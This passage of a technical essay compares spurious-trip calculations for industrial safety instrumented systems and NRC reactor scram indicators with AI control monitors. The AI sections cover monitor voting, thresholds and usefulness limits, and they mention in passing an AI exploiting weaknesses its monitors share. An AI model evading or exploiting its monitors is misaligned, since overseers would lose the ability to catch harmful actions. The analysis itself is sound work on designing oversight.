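| 1oo2 | 0.00096 | SIL 3 | 0.088 | 11 years |
| 2oo2 | 0.0175 | SIL 1 | 0.0044 | 228 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.0011 | SIL 2 | 0.0044 | 228 years |

Going from 1oo2 to 2oo3 cuts spurious trips twentyfold. Nearly all the trips that remain come from shared failures. Two independent false signals would fall within the same 8-hour repair only about once in 117,000 years, while a shared failure trips the plant once in 228 years. The ratio of the two designs' spurious-trip rates is therefore almost exactly 2λ<sub>S</sub>/βλ<sub>S</sub>, or 2/β, which is 20 when β is 10% and would be 40 if β were 5%.

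However, 2oo3 falls just short of the SIL 3 band, which requires a PFD below 0.001. Shared failures contribute 0.00088 to each design's PFD, leaving 0.00012 for independent failures. Independent failures add 0.00008 in a 1oo2 group, which has one pair, but 0.00025 in a 2oo3 group, which has three pairs and therefore exceeds the limit. Testing every ten months instead of every twelve would bring 2oo3 into the band.

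Independent failures matter more here than they did for spurious trips because a hidden fault can last for months, while a false signal lasts 8 hours. This gives a second channel far more time to fail while the first is still faulty.

Failure rates are too uncertain for the difference between 0.00096 and 0.0011 to mean much by itself. Both figures also cover only one group of channels. A complete function has sensors, logic and valves, and their PFDs add up. A 1oo2 group with a PFD of 0.00096 would leave only 0.00004 for everything else in a SIL 3 function.

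The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a complete function that has the same voting as Ye's pipeline (2oo3 transmitters and 1oo2 valves) but duplicated logic. The function's PFD is 0.0013, of which the valves contribute 81%, the transmitters 18% and the logic about 0.1%.

The presentation does not calculate spurious trips, but it lists the failure rates needed to do so. If every safe failure produces a false signal, Ye's formulas give about 0.11 spurious trips a year. The valves cause 63% of these, the logic 36% and the transmitters less than 1%. The logic contributes almost nothing to missed demands, so its share of spurious trips is much larger.

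### How much depends on the beta factor

Both halves of the comparison depend heavily on β, and for a long time engineers in the oil industry had little data on it. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggested values between 11% and 20% for the main types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the standard Norwegian handbook of 2013. The next edition of that handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated its values based on this study.

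For process transmitters, the suggested value rose from 6% to 15%. With the failure rate in the example, that change raises the PFD of a 1oo2 pair from 0.0006 to 0.0014 and lowers the pair from SIL 3 to SIL 2, although the equipment is the same.

The study left out shared causes of false signals. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that these need their own β, because they may differ from the shared causes of misses. For example, a jammed actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. The 10% used above for spurious trips is an assumption, and the twentyfold improvement depends on it. If β for false signals were 20%, the improvement would be tenfold.

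Voting also helps less against false demands, such as the reflected sunlight and the welder's flame. Lundteigen and Rausand add these to the spurious trip rate in full under any voting scheme, since all the detectors may respond to the same flame. Suppose false demands occur once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The total is then 0.138 trips a year for 1oo2 and 0.054 for 2oo3, so the third channel and the stricter vote cut trips by a factor of 2.5 instead of 20.

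### Where the published formulas disagree

IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious trip rate, but neither it nor its parent standard, IEC 61508, has a formula for calculating the rate. Several formulas are in use, and they give different results for the example, mostly for 2oo3.

| Formula | 1oo2, trips per year | 2oo3, trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ye | 0.088 | 0.0044 |
| Rausand's textbook | 0.083 | 0.0044 |
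| ISA report | 0.092 | 0.0044 |
| PDS method | 0.088 | 0.0088 |
| PTQ | 0.088 | 0.0052 |

The first four rows differ in how they treat shared failures. For 1oo2, Ye's formula of 2λ<sub>S</sub> counts a shared false signal twice, once for each channel, although it trips the plant only once. Rausand's textbook corrects this by subtracting β, which gives (2 − β)λ<sub>S</sub>. The ISA report, as Lundteigen and Rausand quote it, adds β instead, which gives (2 + β)λ<sub>S</sub>. If each channel's own failure rate stays the same, shared failures reduce the number of trips, since three channels that fail together cause one trip instead of three. Yet Lundteigen and Rausand reject the equivalent subtraction for 1oo3 because it implies such a reduction.

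The more important disagreement concerns 2oo3. The simple beta factor model assumes that a shared cause always affects every channel. The PDS method, from the Norwegian petroleum industry, allows for causes that affect only two of the three. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists the method's correction factors, including a factor of 2 on β for 2oo3. One way to get this factor is to assume that half the causes that affect a given pair also affect the third channel. All three channels then fail together at the rate 0.5βλ<sub>S</sub>, and each of the three pairs fails without the third at the same rate, for a total of 2βλ<sub>S</sub>. On this model, replacing 1oo2 with 2oo3 cuts trips tenfold.

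Formulas for missed demands differ in the same way. The 61508 Association notes that IEC 61508 multiplies β by 1.5 for 2oo3, which would raise the PFD in the example from 0.0011 to 0.0015. The PDS factor would raise it to about 0.002. With either factor, 2oo3 falls clearly short of SIL 3.

The last row comes from the refining magazine PTQ (2024), whose formula leaves out shared failures and uses the time between tests where Ye uses the repair time. In effect, it assumes that a false signal from one channel may go unnoticed for months. Its result for 2oo3 is close to Ye's only by coincidence, since testing twice as often would roughly halve PTQ's result but leave Ye's unchanged. PTQ offers its equations only for comparing designs and warns against using them for real PFD calculations.

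*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) found weaknesses in the existing formulas and proposed new ones, but the field still hasn't settled on one set. The choice of formula can matter less than what the system is designed to do when it detects a fault in itself. Ye notes that some systems trip on dangerous faults found by their own diagnostics, as well as on false signals. The transmitter in the 61508 Association's example has 0.5 safe failures and 0.8 detected dangerous failures per million hours. If both kinds count as votes to trip, the rate for each transmitter is 2.6 times as high as with safe failures alone.

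### Voting among AI monitors

The same reasoning applies to AI monitors, but the arithmetic is simpler. Each monitor judges every action separately, so the calculation needs only the chance of error per action, not a test interval or repair time. Suppose each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and misses 20% of harmful ones.

If either of two monitors may block an action and their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.2² = 4% of the time. A harmless action goes ahead only if neither flags it, so the false-block rate is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. If both must agree, false blocks fall to 0.01² = 0.01%, but misses rise to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If two of three must agree, the rates are

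$$\text{false blocks} = 3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.03\%$$

$$\text{misses} = 3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 10.4\%$$

Two-of-three voting therefore beats a single monitor on both misses and false alarms, as 2oo3 beats 1oo1 in a plant. This advantage depends on the monitors making errors independently. If they share all their errors, any number of them performs the same as one. The middle column of the next table assumes that the monitors act as one in half of all cases and independently in the rest.

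| Rule for blocking | Independent errors: false blocks, misses | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1%, 20% | 1%, 20% | 1%, 20% |
| Either of two | 2%, 4% | 1.5%, 12% | 1%, 20% |
| Both of two | 0.01%, 36% | 0.5%, 28% | 1%, 20% |
| Two of three | 0.03%, 10.4% | 0.5%, 15% | 1%, 20% |

The reduction in false blocks is especially sensitive to shared errors. Two-of-three voting makes false blocks 34 times rarer than with a single monitor if errors are independent, but only about twice as rare if half the errors are shared. Even with 10% shared, the false-block rate is 0.13%, four times the independent figure, because independent errors rarely coincide and shared errors soon cause most of the false blocks.

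If false blocks on different actions are independent, a single monitor interrupts 63% of harmless 100-action tasks. Two-of-three voting interrupts 3% if the monitors' errors are independent and 40% if half their errors are shared. If each interrupted task goes to the weaker trusted model, and the success rates are the earlier 80% for the untrusted model and 50% for the trusted one, usefulness is 61% with one monitor, 79% with three independent monitors and 68% with three that share half their errors.

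AI monitors probably share many of their errors, because most false blocks resemble the false demands that voting in a plant does not filter out. If none of the monitors has a record that a user authorised a deletion, all three may block it. Mistakes in telling harmless commands from destructive ones should overlap less, particularly between monitors built on different models. Misses may also overlap, even if the AI does not deliberately exploit weaknesses its monitors share.

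Hauge, Hoem and colleagues divide the remedies for shared failures into removing the cause and breaking the link between the channels, for instance by measuring the same thing in two different ways. For AI monitors, removing a cause might mean giving them the missing permissions. Breaking the link might mean using models with different training, or having one monitor read the AI's commands while another checks their effects. A developer can measure how much this helps by running all the monitors on the same harmless actions and counting how often they are wrong together. If two monitors each err on 1% of these actions, and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1 in 10,000. If both are wrong on 50 in 10,000, half of each monitor's errors coincide with the other's.

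Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action only if its quick check and its slower check both flag it, as in 2oo2 voting. The company's error rates imply that the slower check clears about 95% of the actions the quick check wrongly flags, but also about 11% of those it rightly flags. Adding the slower check therefore reduces false alarms and increases misses, as 2oo2 voting would predict.

### Moving a single monitor's threshold

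A developer can also trade one error for the other without adding a monitor. Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Plotting the two error rates for every possible threshold traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which usually shows the share of harmful actions caught (1 minus the miss rate) instead of the miss rate.

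Suppose the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve, and those of harmful actions follow another of the same width but with a higher centre. If the monitor's present threshold gives the error rates used above, 1% and 20%, other thresholds would give the following rates.

| False flags | Misses |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 6% |

Real scores need not follow bell curves, but lowering a monitor's threshold always trades more false blocks for fewer misses. The table also allows a comparison between a single monitor and voting. Lowering one monitor's threshold until it flags 2% of harmless actions reduces misses to 13%, whereas two independent monitors, either of which may block, miss 4% at the same false-block rate. The gap is wider at 0.03% false blocks, where the single monitor misses 60% and two-of-three voting misses 10.4%. If the monitors'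 errors were fully shared, voting would do no better than a single monitor.

The ROC curve describes one monitor's errors per action, while the frontier between safety and usefulness describes the results of the whole system. To get from one to the other, a developer needs to know how many actions a task contains, what happens after a block, and how much harm a missed action can do. If those stay fixed, each threshold gives one safety score and one usefulness score, and moving the threshold trades one for the other. The frontier consists of the best options from every available design, so a poor monitor may not reach the frontier at any threshold.

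A better monitor improves the tradeoff between misses and false flags. If the two bell curves were 4 standard deviations apart instead of about 3.2, the developer could keep false flags at 1% and reduce misses from 20% to about 5%, or keep misses at 20% and reduce false flags to 0.08%. The developer could also reduce both by smaller amounts.

Plants can make the same kind of gain. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* identifies voting arrangements that lower both the PFD and the spurious trip rate. In the earlier example, adding a fourth channel and using 2oo4 voting would give a PFD of 0.00088, which is within the SIL 3 band, and 0.0044 trips a year, as few as with 2oo3. The plant would need one more instrument.

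For an AI, a minimum usefulness limits how many false alarms a developer may accept to reduce misses. With tasks of 100 actions and the same two models, a minimum of 77% allows the safeguards to hand over 10% of harmless tasks, which means falsely blocking about 0.1% of actions. At that limit, the single monitor would miss about 46% of harmful actions. Three independent monitors under two-of-three voting, with thresholds adjusted to the same limit, would miss about 5%.

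## How plants decide how many spurious trips to allow

The 77% minimum in that example was an assumption. Error-rate calculations can show how many misses a given minimum would cause, but not what the minimum should be. Similarly, plant owners can calculate how often a design will trip spuriously, but they still have to decide how many spurious trips to accept.

### A blank for the owner to fill in

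IEC 61511 requires a safety requirements specification before anyone designs a safety instrumented system. This document sets out what each safety instrumented function (SIF) must detect, what it must do and how reliably. Clause 10.3.2 lists 29 things the document must contain, and the seventeenth, as Ye quotes it, is the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF". The standard gives no number or formula for this rate.

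The limit on spurious trips has to be usable. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) reports that the second edition requires the specification to be clear, precise, verifiable, maintainable and feasible, which the first edition only suggested. "As few trips as practicable" would presumably fail that test because nobody could check it, whereas a designer can compare "one trip in ten years" with a calculation.

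Engineers get far more help setting the SIL. The introduction to the 2016 edition calls the SIL one of two concepts fundamental to the standard. Under the first edition, IEC (2003), engineers must derive it from the risk reduction the function has to provide. Suppose the pressure in Ye's pipeline would reach the danger point once every ten years, and the owner can tolerate a burst no more than once every 5,000 years. The function then has to make bursts 500 times rarer, so its PFD can be at most 0.002, which requires SIL 2.

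The standard doesn't prescribe a SIL for any particular plant either. Part 3 of IEC 61511 illustrates methods for determining the SIL and leaves the result to the people who know the application. But they have a scale, a choice of methods and a starting point in tolerable risk to help them set the SIL, and only one line in a list to help them set the trip rate.

The two limits also call for weighing costs differently. A note in the first edition describes a principle, accepted in many countries, that owners should keep adding safety measures until the cost becomes disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An owner may therefore have to spend more on safety than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would justify. No such principle applies to a trip that only loses production, so the owner can treat it as an ordinary business expense.

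Perhaps for these reasons, many engineers skip the requirement. Ye finds that they often ignore it because they associate spurious trips only with safe failures and focus on the PFD and the SIL.

### The same event in five documents

A valve that closes by itself counts as a safe failure under IEC 61508 but as a critical failure in OREDA, a reliability database for oil and gas equipment. Lundteigen and Rausand compare how these and three other documents treat spurious activation.

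| Document | Treatment of spurious trips |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508, the parent standard | Safe failures, which bring the plant to a safe state |
| IEC 61511, for the process industries | Designers must estimate the rate and consider it when choosing a design |
| ISO/TR 12489, for the petroleum industry | Engineers should balance safety and production, and confirm the balance by analysis |
| ISA-TR84.00.02, for the process industries | Engineers should consider the trip rate along with the unavailability of the protection |
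| OREDA | Critical failures, because they reduce production availability |

IEC 61508 classifies a failure by whether the protection would still have worked, while OREDA classifies it by whether the plant kept running, so they don't really contradict each other.

ISO/TR 12489 goes furthest in treating spurious and dangerous failures together. Signoret and Collas, two engineers who led its development, criticise the common idea that risk disappears once a plant reaches its safe state (*ISO/TR 12489 Executive summary*, 2016). In oil and gas production, for example, pressure can build up after a shutdown. ISO/TR 12489 therefore includes methods for estimating how often spurious failures occur, so that engineers can look for a good compromise between the two kinds of failure. However, it is only guidance (Brissaud, *Review of the calculation methods of ISO/TR 12489*, 2022), so an owner who prefers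 another compromise doesn't break any rule.

The documents don't agree on which events count as spurious trips. Lundteigen and Rausand quote the ISA report as defining a spurious trip as an unintended process shutdown. Under the PDS method, the activation of a single element, such as one transmitter, is enough. In the earlier comparison of designs, three transmitters with 2oo3 voting would trip the plant spuriously about once in 228 years, but at least one of the three would give a false signal about once in eight years. With a limit of one spurious trip in ten years, the group would pass easily under the first definition and fail under the second. A limit on an AI's "false blocks" would be ambiguous in the same way unless the operator first decided whether to count a flag that a second check clears.

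### From an infinite rate to one trip in ten years

The most practical advice on setting a maximum spurious-trip rate comes from Ed Marszal, who discusses clause 10.3.2 in a Kenexis podcast episode recorded in March 2025. He begins with plants where the rate hardly matters. If a batch plant can restart five minutes after a trip, its owner can enter infinity as the maximum. Marszal considers this completely valid because it records that the owner has thought about spurious trips and doesn't need to spend money on preventing them.

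The arithmetic supports him. A trip every month would cost such a plant one hour a year. (This assumes that a five-minute stop doesn't spoil the batch. If it does, the cost of a trip includes the batch.)

Elsewhere, Marszal thinks a blanket limit of one trip in five or ten years is not unreasonable, because trips cost money and plants are generally most dangerous when shutting down and restarting. He offers no calculation for those figures.

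He objects strongly to setting the limit for each function separately, which he calls "kind of dumb". A plant's owner cares about how often the plant stops, and a trip of any function may stop it. If a plant has 40 such functions and each trips once in ten years, as its own limit allows, the plant stops four times a year. To keep the whole plant to one stop in ten years, each function could trip only once in 400 years. Even the 2oo3 group, at one trip in 228 years, would not meet that limit.

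The first edition of the standard was closer to Marszal's view because it listed the maximum allowable rate without the words "for each SIF". He works around the present wording by writing the limit once, as a general requirement for the plant, and adding separate limits for the equipment that needs them.

### Putting a price on trips

Where a trip only costs money, an owner can do better than a round number. Suppose a spurious trip costs $1 million in lost production, repairs and restarting. In the earlier comparison, a pair of sensors with 1oo2 voting tripped the plant 0.088 times a year (0.0876 before rounding). Adding a third sensor and changing to 2oo3 voting reduced this to 0.0044. The saving is

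$$(0.0876-0.0044)\times \$1{,}000{,}000 \approx \$83{,}000\ \text{a year}$$

The owner must weigh this saving against the cost of buying, installing, testing and maintaining the third sensor. If those costs averaged $10,000 a year, the sensor would be an excellent investment, and it would still break even if a trip cost only $120,000. Over a 20-year life, with savings discounted at 10% a year, the reduction in trips is worth about $700,000 today.

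This calculation is less sensitive to some of the doubtful assumptions than the comparison of rates was. If the beta factor for false signals were 20% instead of 10%, the saving would fall only to $79,000. False demands would not change the saving, because they add the same number of trips to both designs. The rate of false signals matters much more. The saving would be about $250,000 if the true rate were three times the assumed rate, and about $28,000 if it were a third of it.

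The third sensor also makes the function slightly less safe, because 2oo3 voting raises the PFD from 0.00096 to 0.0011. With one demand every ten years and an accident that costs $100 million, the expected loss from accidents rises by about $1,700 a year. That is far less than $83,000, but if the function needs SIL 3, the owner can't simply subtract one from the other. The owner first has to bring the PFD back below 0.001, for instance by testing more often, and then compare costs among the designs that qualify.

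So far this only chooses between two designs. To get a limit, the owner can divide the yearly loss it is willing to accept by the cost of one trip:

$$\text{maximum trip rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable loss per year}}{\text{cost of one trip}}$$

If each spurious trip costs $1 million, an owner willing to lose $20,000 a year would allow 0.02 trips a year, or one every 50 years. The 2oo3 group meets that limit, but the 1oo2 pair does not. As the cost of a trip approaches zero, the permitted rate approaches Marszal's figure of infinity. His figure of one trip in ten years would mean accepting a loss of $100,000 a year at $1 million a trip.

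The acceptable loss should depend on what further improvement would cost. The 2oo3 group's remaining trips cost about $4,400 a year, so an additional sensor is worth at most that much per year for preventing trips. A stricter limit would force the owner to spend more on avoiding trips than the trips cost.

### A valve that needs its own limit

Money is the wrong basis for the limit when a trip can hurt people. Marszal's example is a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products by reacting it with hydrogen at high pressure. If the reaction starts to run away, a depressuring valve opens and vents the reactor to the flare, the tall stack where a refinery burns off gas.

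If this valve opens unnecessarily, the sudden drop in pressure can damage equipment and may strip the corrosion-resistant metal lining from the inside of the reactor. The vessel might later corrode and leak. The flare may also become large enough to injure people on the site, or receive liquid that it can't handle. The first edition of IEC 61511 covers a related danger by requiring the specification to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several units venting to the same flare.

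Because a spurious opening of the valve creates a new hazard, a company can derive the limit on such openings from the risk it tolerates, as it does for a SIL. Suppose one spurious opening in 100 injures somebody, and the company tolerates such an injury at most once in 10,000 years. It can then allow at most one spurious opening every 100 years.

That limit has to apply to the valve, because many measurements and functions can open it. Suppose six functions share the valve, each function's sensors cause 0.0044 false openings a year, and the valve opens by itself 0.02 times a year.

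| Method | False openings per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| One function alone: 0.0044 + 0.02 | 0.024 | 41 years |
| Adding up the six functions' rates | 0.146 | 7 years |
| Counting each cause once: 6 × 0.0044 + 0.02 | 0.046 | 22 years |

Only the last line is correct. The first line omits five of the six sets of sensors, and the second line counts the valve's own failures six times. An owner who required each function to trip no more than once in 40 years would approve this design, even though the valve would open needlessly almost five times as often as the company can tolerate.

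Designers can also change which way the valve fails. Most shutdown valves need air pressure to hold them in their normal position, so a loss of air causes a trip. In many hydrocrackers, a spring instead holds the depressuring valve shut and air pressure opens it. Losing air then disables the protection instead of venting the reactor. The standard permits this if the plant can detect a broken circuit or a loss of power and has a backup supply. An AI operator makes a similar choice when deciding whether work should stop or continue while a monitor is offline.

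### Spurious trip levels

SILs sort functions by how much safety they provide. *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL*, by the consultancy Risknowlogy, describes a proposed equivalent for spurious trips, in which a higher level means fewer trips. Each company decides how much a trip must cost to require each level. Risknowlogy gives the following example, with the probability band for each level in functions that rarely face a demand.

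| Level | Cost of one trip | Probability of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 to €500,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | €500,000 to €1 million | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | €1 million to €5 million | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | €5 million to €10 million | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| 5 | €10 million to €20 million | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| 6 | €20 million to €50 million | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |

Trips that cost less than €100,000 need no level, and the scale has no top.

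This method is attractive because a company makes its decision about money once, and engineers can then look up the requirement for each function. But the example is far stricter about expensive trips than their cost alone can justify. From the top of level 1 to the top of level 6, the cost of a trip rises by a factor of 100 while the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100,000, so the largest expected loss falls from €50,000 to €50. The likely reason is that the probability bands follow the tenfold steps of the SIL scale, while the cost bands are narrower.

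Risknowlogy also doesn't give a time period for the probability. If the probability is the chance of a trip within a year, the 1oo2 pair with 0.088 trips a year is at level 1. If it is the share of time the function spends wrongly tripped, which would be closer to how engineers define the PFD, and each trip takes 8 hours to repair, the probability is 0.00008 and the pair is at level 4. A trip rate per year avoids this ambiguity.

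There is little sign that the spurious trip level has spread beyond its promoter, Risknowlogy, which presents it as its own invention and acknowledges that the standards don't define it. Lundteigen and Rausand don't include it in their comparison, and Marszal explains how to meet clause 10.3.2 without it. Risknowlogy itself certified two high-pressure valve assemblies under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in May 2026.

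Another limitation for AI is that the scheme counts only trips caused by internal failures of the safety system, which would leave out most of an AI's false blocks. An AI operator could grade work by the cost of an interruption, as the scheme does, but would have to count every false block.

### Stating a limit for an AI

IEC 61511 requires plant owners to state a limit on spurious trips but does not set one itself. A rule on AI usefulness could likewise require each operator to state, before choosing safeguards, how much useful work the system must still do. The wording that Ye quotes requires only the rate, not the reasons for it. But Derbyshire describes mandatory safety assessments before a plant starts up and periodically during operation, and an assessor can ask how the owner chose the rate. An AI rule would do better to require the reasons explicitly, because AI operators have no established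 practice to rely on.

The argument for this approach is that workloads differ widely. Anthropic's false-block rate and that of Ji and colleagues differ fiftyfold, so a single prescribed percentage would be trivial for some operators to meet and impossible for others. The cost of an interruption also varies. Suppose an operator will accept an average loss of $1 a task from false blocks. If halting a task costs $20 of somebody's time, 5% of tasks can be falsely halted. If the task is a database migration and halting it costs $2,000, the limit is 0.05%. Some work, such as drafts that an AI can restart by itself overnight, may need no limit, as with the batch plant.

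Writing down the minimum usefulness before measuring the system also makes it harder to change the minimum to match the result. An operator who measures first and gets 68% can easily decide that 68% is enough.

Marszal's complaint about limits for each function also applies to AI monitors. In the earlier example, a minimum usefulness of 77% allowed the safeguards to block about 0.1% of harmless actions. Suppose an operator allows each of five monitors to block that share, and any one of them can block an action. If their errors are independent, they interrupt 39% of harmless 100-action tasks. If every interrupted task goes to the weaker model, usefulness falls to 68%, nine points below the minimum, even though each monitor is within its limit. The limit should therefore apply to completed work, with a separate, stricter limit for any task that is dangerous to interrupt.

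One objection to copying the clause is that if engineers often ignore a requirement in an established standard, AI operators could easily treat a similar one as paperwork. They could also write "infinity" where false blocks matter, or choose a minimum so low that any system would meet it. Requiring operators to give reasons helps only if someone competent reads them.

A more serious worry is that the minimum usefulness might be set too high. A plant with a trip limit also has a SIL, which engineers derive separately, based on tolerable risk. If a design trips too often, they have to improve it while keeping the PFD within its limit. AI developers have no equivalent of the SIL that they can verify with similar confidence. The minimum usefulness might then be the only firm number in the specification, and whenever usefulness and safety conflicted, the operator could meet that minimum by loosening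 the safeguards. The operator would gain the extra output, while other people might bear much of the harm from the extra misses.

A stated minimum can still be a reason to improve the monitors, pay for more review or not run the system at all, but it shouldn't be used to justify more misses than a separately set safety limit allows. Operators would still be choosing their own numbers. A regulator could instead set common thresholds, as the American nuclear regulator does for unplanned reactor shutdowns.

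## How a regulator limits shutdowns: the US reactor indicator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, tracks how often each reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Either the automatic protection system or an operator can start a rapid shutdown, called a scram. The NRC compares each reactor's scram rate with three fixed thresholds and becomes more involved as the rate passes each one. Each of these thresholds has a published derivation, unlike Marszal's figure of one trip in five or ten years.

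### Scrams per 7,000 critical hours

A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, which in practice means that it is running. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{unplanned scrams in the last four quarters}}{\text{critical hours in the last four quarters}}\times 7{,}000$$

A reactor that runs for 80% of a year accumulates about 7,000 critical hours, so the value is roughly the number of scrams in a normal year. Callaway, a plant with one reactor in Missouri, had one scram and 7,812.6 critical hours in 2007, according to data on the NRC's website. Its value was

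$$\frac{1}{7{,}812.6}\times 7{,}000 \approx 0.9$$

Dividing by running time prevents an idle reactor from scoring well merely because it had no chance to scram, but the result is misleading when the reactor has run only briefly. With fewer than 2,333 critical hours, a single scram gives a value above 3.0, the lowest threshold. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), which describes a trial version of the indicator, therefore requires at least 2,400 critical hours before any value is calculated.

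The NRC counts every unplanned scram, manual or automatic, whether or not the reactor needed it. The total therefore mixes spurious trips with correct responses to real demands. The NRC uses the indicator to estimate how often events occur that could develop into an accident, not to score the protection system. Needless scrams matter to that estimate because even they disturb the plant, and other equipment then has to remove the heat the fuel still gives off.

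Counting every scram also avoids arguments about which ones were justified. An AI operator could do the same by counting all blocks, as the team at Gusto did with its sessions. But this count would rise if the AI attempted more harmful actions, so a high count might only mean that the safeguards were working.

### Where the three thresholds come from

The NRC labels performance by colour. A value of 3.0 or less is Green.

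| Value | Band | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3.0 | White | About 95% of plants had stayed out of this band |
| Above 6.0 | Yellow | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| Above 25.0 | Red | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, supplied the highest value each plant had recorded. To set the lowest threshold, the NRC then chose a round number that would leave about 95% of plants in the Green band. It preferred this to adding two standard deviations to the average, because a few very poor plants would raise both the average and the standard deviation, loosening the limit for every plant.

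A limit of 3.0 is well above a typical reactor's rate. In a trial that began in October 2000, 21 reactors had eight scrams in six months, or about 0.8 per reactor per year. The margin allows for bad luck. If scrams occur at random at that rate, a reactor with 7,000 critical hours has about a 1% chance of exceeding 3.0 in a given year. With a limit of 1.0, the chance would be 19%, and the NRC would spend much of its time investigating ordinary reactors. Chance should affect AI operators' measurements less because they have far more events to count. A handover rate of 10%, measured on 10,000 independent tasks, is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

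The two higher thresholds come from probabilistic risk assessments, which are models of how an initial disturbance and further equipment failures could together lead to core damage. Core damage frequency is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year. The NRC and its contractors used 13 models, and NEI supplied results from 12 more, to find the scram rates that would raise core damage frequency by the amounts in the table. The smaller amount matches existing NRC guidance on permanent changes to a plant, which treats any larger increase as unacceptable. The NRC acknowledges, though, that no regulation clearly defines unacceptable risk as a number, so someone still had to decide how much risk to tolerate, as with a SIL.

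The thresholds imply a rough risk for each scram. If a reactor normally has one scram a year, five more would add 1 in 100,000 to its core damage frequency, or 2 in a million per scram. Twenty-four more would add 1 in 10,000, or about 4 in a million per scram. The two results would agree if risk rose in proportion to scrams, so the difference gives some idea of how approximate the thresholds are.

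The results also explain why the Red threshold is so high. A value of 25 means a scram every 12 days of operation, and a plant's owner would presumably have acted long before scrams became that frequent. A limit based only on danger can allow far more scrams than most plants already have.

A limit set by comparing plants with each other can go out of date. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the 3.0 threshold has not changed since the programme began in 2000, although the fleet's performance has improved. One advantage of a fixed threshold is that every plant can meet it. If the NRC recalculated it each year from the fleet's performance, about 5% of plants would always exceed it, however good they were.

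### Callaway's three scrams

Callaway crossed the 3.0 threshold in 2020. The News Tribune, a local newspaper, reports that the first scram, in April, came after a valve that regulates the reactor's feedwater malfunctioned, and the second, in September, after a generator fault. The third came on December 24. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (2021) attributes it to a problem with the main generator, which is not a safety system.

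Three scrams exceed the threshold only if the reactor has run for fewer than 7,000 critical hours. They give a value of exactly 3.0 at 7,000 hours and 3.2 at 6,500, and would have given 2.7 with the hours Callaway ran in 2007. The plant began a refuelling outage in October 2020, and NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that the NRC acted because of the three scrams combined with unusually low running time.

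The NRC moved Callaway from the highest of its five performance categories, where plants get only routine inspections, to the second. According to NRC's *Annual Assessment Letter for Callaway Plant* (2022), the move meant an additional inspection to check that the owner, Ameren Missouri, understood the root causes and had acted promptly and effectively to prevent a repeat. Ameren reported in January 2022 that it was ready, and the NRC scheduled the inspection for March, almost 15 months after the third scram.

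According to *Summary of Public Webinar with Ameren Missouri* (O'Keefe, 2021), NRC staff told a public meeting in July 2021 that the plant had operated safely in 2020. Crossing the lowest threshold prompted an investigation, and an AI operator could respond in the same way if the AI's usefulness fell slightly below its minimum.

The December scram also kept the reactor shut until August 2, 2021. The indicator counts that seven-month shutdown the same as one lasting a few hours, so it is a poor measure of lost production. An AI operator who counted halted tasks but not how long they stayed halted would have the same problem.

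### The dispute over manual scrams

Some industry representatives objected to the indicator when the NRC was introducing it in 2000. An operator who sees trouble developing may have only minutes to decide whether to scram the reactor by hand. If every manual scram brings the plant closer to a threshold, the operator might hesitate when shutting down is right.

The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. The NRC defined these as unplanned responses to abnormal conditions that take the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes, by any means. The operators of the 21 reactors then tested the replacement for six months while still reporting the existing indicator.

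NRC (2002) reports that both versions captured the same eight events. But when NRC staff reviewed the 92 scrams reported across the industry in 2000, they found 13 that the replacement would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of these, but the working group couldn't find one for the other seven. The NRC also concluded that the replacement did not resolve the original concern, because a quick manual shutdown would still count. An operator might have been tempted to take longer than 15 minutes to keep a shutdown out of the figures. The NRC kept the existing indicator.

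This was a good reason to reject the replacement, but it didn't settle whether the indicator makes operators hesitate to scram manually. The trial compared two ways of counting shutdowns that happened, so neither count would include a manual scram that an operator avoided because of the indicator. Leaving manual scrams out of the count would remove the penalty, but the NRC would then miss real disturbances that operators had ended by hand.

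People who review an AI's actions could face the same pressure if every action they stop lowers a usefulness score. Measuring usefulness on tasks known to be harmless would help, because stopping a suspicious action in live work would then not lower the score. The test tasks would have to resemble ordinary work, or reviewers might recognise them and approve every action in them.

### A threshold without a risk model

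A related indicator covers scrams with complications, in which operators have to deal with another problem besides the shutdown, such as losing the main feedwater supply. Its only threshold is one such scram in four quarters. The NRC chose this threshold to identify outliers, and a check against industry data from 1995 to 2000 showed that about 5% of plants would have exceeded it.

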